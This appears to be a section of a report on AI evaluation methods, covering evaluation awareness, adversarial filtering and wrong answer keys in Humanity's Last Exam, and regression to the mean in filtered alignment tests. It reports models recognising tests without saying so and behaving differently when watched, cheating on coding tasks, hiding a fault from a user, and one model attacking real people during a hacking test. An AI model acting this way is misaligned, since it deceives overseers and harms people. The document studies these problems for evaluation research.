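Models don't always say so when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the British institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions. A developer who relied on what the models said would have thought the problem was shrinking. The reductions reported for Petri 2.0 have the same limitation, because they cover only awareness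 that a model states.

It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites an Anthropic analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity that linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

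Experiments that change the level of evaluation awareness have had mixed results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks when the audits became more realistic, though even their best audits usually failed to fool the judge. In the experiment with criticised messages, concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5.

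A model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test of its hacking skills. In recreations of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. Good behaviour in that case deserves less trust, because the model may be behaving well to pass the test.

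### Many questions with one shared flaw

Generated tests are so cheap that a developer can make the sampling error tiny. A flaw that all the questions share doesn't shrink in the same way. If the true rate of a behaviour is $p$, a test has $n$ independent questions, and a shared flaw shifts every score by $b$, the typical error is about

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The flaw might be an obvious exam format, a narrow range of subjects or a misunderstanding of the behaviour. With a true rate of 50 per cent and invented values for the flaw:

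| Test | Questions | Shift from the shared flaw | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 60 | 3 points | 7.1 points |
| Generated | 1,000 | 3 points | 3.4 points |
| Generated | 1,000 | 10 points | 10.1 points |
| Generated | 10,000 | 10 points | 10.0 points |

The generated test is better than the hand-written one if its flaw is no worse. If its flaw is much worse, 60 careful questions are better than any number of generated ones, and the larger test is also more misleading because its margin of error looks so small. For the gender-bias test, the generated and hand-written sentences agreed, so the extra 2,940 sentences improved the test. For power-seeking, the two sets disagreed by 63 points, and more questions of either kind wouldn't have helped.

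A developer can check for this problem by having people write a smaller set of questions on the same behaviour without seeing the generated set. If the true gap between the two sets is ten points, 300 human-written questions and 1,000 generated ones would reveal it about 86 per cent of the time. Perez and colleagues had crowdworkers write between 300 and 1,000 questions for each behaviour, so the work is manageable. Agreement between the sets is only partly reassuring. If both test what a model says it would do about a faulty boiler, neither shows what it does when the boiler's owner asks for help with the log.

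## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

Adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong, makes a test harder. It also collects questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The test is then unfairly hard for the models used to filter it, and an alignment test made this way makes misbehaviour look more common than it is. Writing the questions carefully does not prevent this, because the filter acts on finished questions, whoever wrote them.

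### Why test makers filter against models

A test can't rank models that all score near the top. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models had passed 90 per cent on MMLU, which was once hard. Dropping the questions that models already answer correctly can reveal differences between models again, and it takes only a few model calls per question.

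Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, describes several ways of selecting questions that models fail. Some early test makers removed examples that were easy for a model, and others kept human-written examples only if a model got them wrong. More recent filters use several models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. For TruthfulQA, their 2021 test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans filtered 437 questions against GPT-3 and wrote the other 380 without testing them on it.

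Alignment researchers do much the same when they save the scenarios in which a model misbehaved and drop the rest.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors supplied a short answer and a worked solution with each question. An automatic check then ran the question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

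Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that models would fail, and about 13,000 questions succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve these, and further rounds cut them to about 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500, plus a private set. Prizes totalling $500,000 went to the best 550 questions. On the finished test, o1 scored 8 per cent and the other models used for filtering scored lower. The paper calls the low scores "partially by design".

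The answers were the weak point, because many questions were so specialised that the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. A contributor's wrong answer could therefore pass both checks. Models that disagreed with it were counted as failing the question, and a reviewer could approve the question without solving it.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. HLE's answer was less than 1, on the grounds that the hardware introduces small numerical differences when running them. The algorithm's rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the algorithm would have been marked wrong, which would have helped keep the question in the test.

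### How many of the answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked HLE's chemistry and biology answers against published research, using both people and AI. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found about 29 per cent of them incorrect or misleading. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran their own checks and got lower figures:

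| Who checked | Subjects | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Conflict with published research | About 29% |
| HLE's makers | Chemistry, biology and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| HLE's makers | Chemistry, biology and health | Disagreement remains after several reviews and the author's reply | About 18% |
| HLE's makers | All | Disagreement remains after students solve a sample and discuss it with authors and organisers | 15.4% |

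Most of the gap between 29 and 18 per cent seems to come from the method, since the makers' figure rises to 25 per cent when one expert's dissent is enough to count against an answer. The makers argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the question, and that some answers rest on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. Both points are fair, but an answer that only its contributor can vouch for is a poor basis for marking a model wrong, and even a rate of 15 per cent is high.

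Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by several models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these counts don't show how many answers were wrong.

Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the text-only questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer, and between 7.8 and 11.5 points on all the text-only questions. Dividing the second gain by the first implies that the experts changed about a quarter of the text-only set. Part of the gain may be circular, though. Models' answers helped the experts find doubtful questions and sometimes repair them, so the new answer key may favour the answers models tend to give.

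The repairs also made models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Humanity's Last Exam had interpreted large gaps as a sign that models don't recognise their limits, but some of the confident answers marked wrong were evidently correct.

### Why a stronger filter makes a worse test

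Suppose a share $e$ of the submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the filtering model always "fails" those. If it solves a share $s$ of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys among the questions it leaves is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

With 1,000 submissions and 5 per cent wrong keys:

| Sound questions the model solves | Questions kept | Wrong keys among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
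| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | About 60 | 50 | 84% |

The same 50 bad questions are in every row, but a stronger model removes more of the sound ones. Upgrading the filter to make the test harder therefore also makes it less accurate.

HLE's numbers fit this pattern. The models failed on only 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, so keeping only those could have made wrong answer keys up to 5.4 times as common. An error rate of 3 per cent among all attempts could rise to 16 per cent among those kept. This estimate is rough, because contributors could try several versions of one question and later reviews removed some errors. Still, the filter could have produced a test with many wrong keys even if the experts were careful.

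A model may pass a question with a wrong answer key if the contributor's mistake is a common misconception. The model's answer then matches the key, and the filter removes the question. The calculation assumes that models always fail such questions, so it applies best to slips and oversights that a model is unlikely to repeat.

Wrong keys matter more as scores rise. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent on HLE with tools. If 15.4 per cent of the keys are wrong and no model ever matches one, they would account for 17 per cent of the marks that o1 lost in 2025, but 60 per cent of those that Fable 5.2 lost. A perfect model would score 84.6 per cent, and a higher score would suggest that the model had learned the wrong answers.

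HLE's makers planned for this with HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending. They have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models get one attempt at each without tools, so results on it aren't comparable with the 74.2 per cent. Cutting the test from 2,500 questions to 1,000 widens the margin of error for a score of 70 per cent from about 1.8 points to 2.8, but the refinement is worth that loss of precision if it removed even a few points of error.

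### The penalty for models that did the filtering

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) filtered language tests against one model at a time and compared model rankings before and after. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never improved. Stronger filters also left more questions on which models did no better than chance, which makes any ranking less reliable.

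Li explains why a panel has the same problem. Suppose a panel of four models, including model A, keeps a question if fewer than half of them solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves a question, the panel keeps it when A fails and drops it when A succeeds, because A's success brings the count to two of four. Whenever A's vote decides, the test keeps A's failures and drops its successes. A's vote can therefore never raise A's score on the same answers used for filtering, whatever the panel or the threshold.

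The penalty for models on the panel shrinks as the panel grows. In Li's simulations with past results, a model on a panel of eight lost 4.1 points on a programming test and 6.5 on MMLU. The loss fell to 0.4 points with 96 models on the programming panel and to 1.0 with 64 on the MMLU panel. About a third of the programming penalty remained when the models did the same tasks with a different style of prompt, so bad luck on one set of answers doesn't fully explain it. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models also lost about 0.7 points compared with their score under a more mixed panel.

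MMLU-Pro used eight models to filter questions from MMLU. Li found that five of them scored an average of 1.7 points lower on the MMLU questions that were kept than models of similar ability that weren't used for filtering. One of the Llama 2 models scored 5.4 points lower, while Yi-6B scored about one point higher. Li also found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed on the kept questions. In every pair, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama 2, the family that supplied four of the eight filtering models. But human reviewers had also removed some questions, and Li couldn't separate their effect from that of the filtering models. Among models that scored clearly above chance, the order changed no more than it would on a random subset, so the unfairness mostly matters for weak models and close comparisons.

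HLE's rule is stricter than a majority vote, because it removes an exact-answer question if even one model answers correctly. This should lower the score of the strongest model in the panel the most, since it is the most likely to succeed where the others fail.

### Misbehaviour that fades on a second run

A filtered alignment test has a further problem, because a model doesn't behave the same way every time. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 scenarios like the boiler request. The model hides the fault 40 per cent of the time in 100 of them and 2 per cent of the time in the other 900. The developer runs each scenario once and keeps the ones where the model hid the fault.

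| Scenarios | Number | Rate of hiding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All, first run | 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Kept, first run | 58 | 100% |
| Kept, second run | 58 | 28% |

If the scenarios have an average rate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ between them, the expected rate on a second run is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The 28 per cent figure is nearly five times the usual rate because the kept set is harder than the full set. It is also far below 100 per cent, because in 18 of the 58 scenarios the model rarely misbehaves and happened to do so once. This fall is an example of regression to the mean. A developer who retrained the model between the two runs might credit the training with the whole fall, even if the training had changed nothing.

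Every filtering model failed all the exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) at submission, yet those models scored between 2.7 and 8 per cent on the finished test. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes this to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses. One run is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a scenario belongs in a test. Models can be inconsistent even on easy material. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of simple tasks, the top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across four related prompts.

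The closest evidence on misbehaviour comes from an OpenAI comparison by Williams and colleagues. Prompts that earlier models had handled badly were much worse at predicting a new model's misbehaviour than ordinary conversations were. The two sets also differed in other ways, so selecting for failures may explain only part of the gap.

Scenarios with a wrong answer key also make up a larger share of those kept when models mostly behave well. Suppose the judge will count a reasonable answer as misbehaviour in 5 per cent of the scenarios. For example, it might treat "Valve serviced, no issues" as a lie when the laundry owner could already have replaced the valve. If the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the sound scenarios, 72 per cent of the kept ones will be faulty. And if all the failures came from one company's model, that model will look worse than a rival that would have failed in different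 scenarios.

A filtered set can still show how a model fails, or whether a known failure has come back, but not how often the model fails in general.

### Remedies and their cost

Expert review finds the most wrong keys per question after filtering. If the model solved 90 per cent of the sound questions, a reviewer would find a wrong key in about one in three questions, compared with one in 20 before filtering. Reviewers should solve each question before they see its key, and the drop from 25 to 18 per cent in HLE's own check suggests using more than one reviewer. At $100 an hour, having two experts each spend an hour on every question would cost $500,000 for HLE's 2,500 questions, as much as its whole prize pool. Even if they caught four in five wrong keys, the share of questions with wrong keys would fall from 34 to 9.5 per cent, still almost twice the share before filtering. Alignment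 scenarios take less time to review, since one person could read the 58 boiler transcripts in a day.

Test makers can avoid unfairness to the filter models by filtering with some models and ranking others. Li cites a study that chose questions using models from half of the developers and scored models from the other half, though a scored model might still be partly penalized if it is related to another company's filter model. But the strongest models are both the most effective filters and the ones people most want to rank. If the same models must do both, a larger and more mixed panel reduces the penalty but requires more model runs. Li also recommends that test makers name the panel, state how it voted and report its members' scores separately.

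To measure whether training has reduced misbehaviour, a developer can run the old model again alongside the new one, though this doubles the number of runs. In the boiler example, both would score about 28 per cent if the training had no effect.

To measure the usual rate of misbehaviour, the developer needs results from the unfiltered pool or a random sample of it. The 1,000 boiler scenarios give that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Developers filter because most of those runs show only good behaviour and very rare failures may not appear at all. But they have to run the whole pool anyway to find the failures, so they can report the 5.8 per cent beside the 28 without any extra runs.
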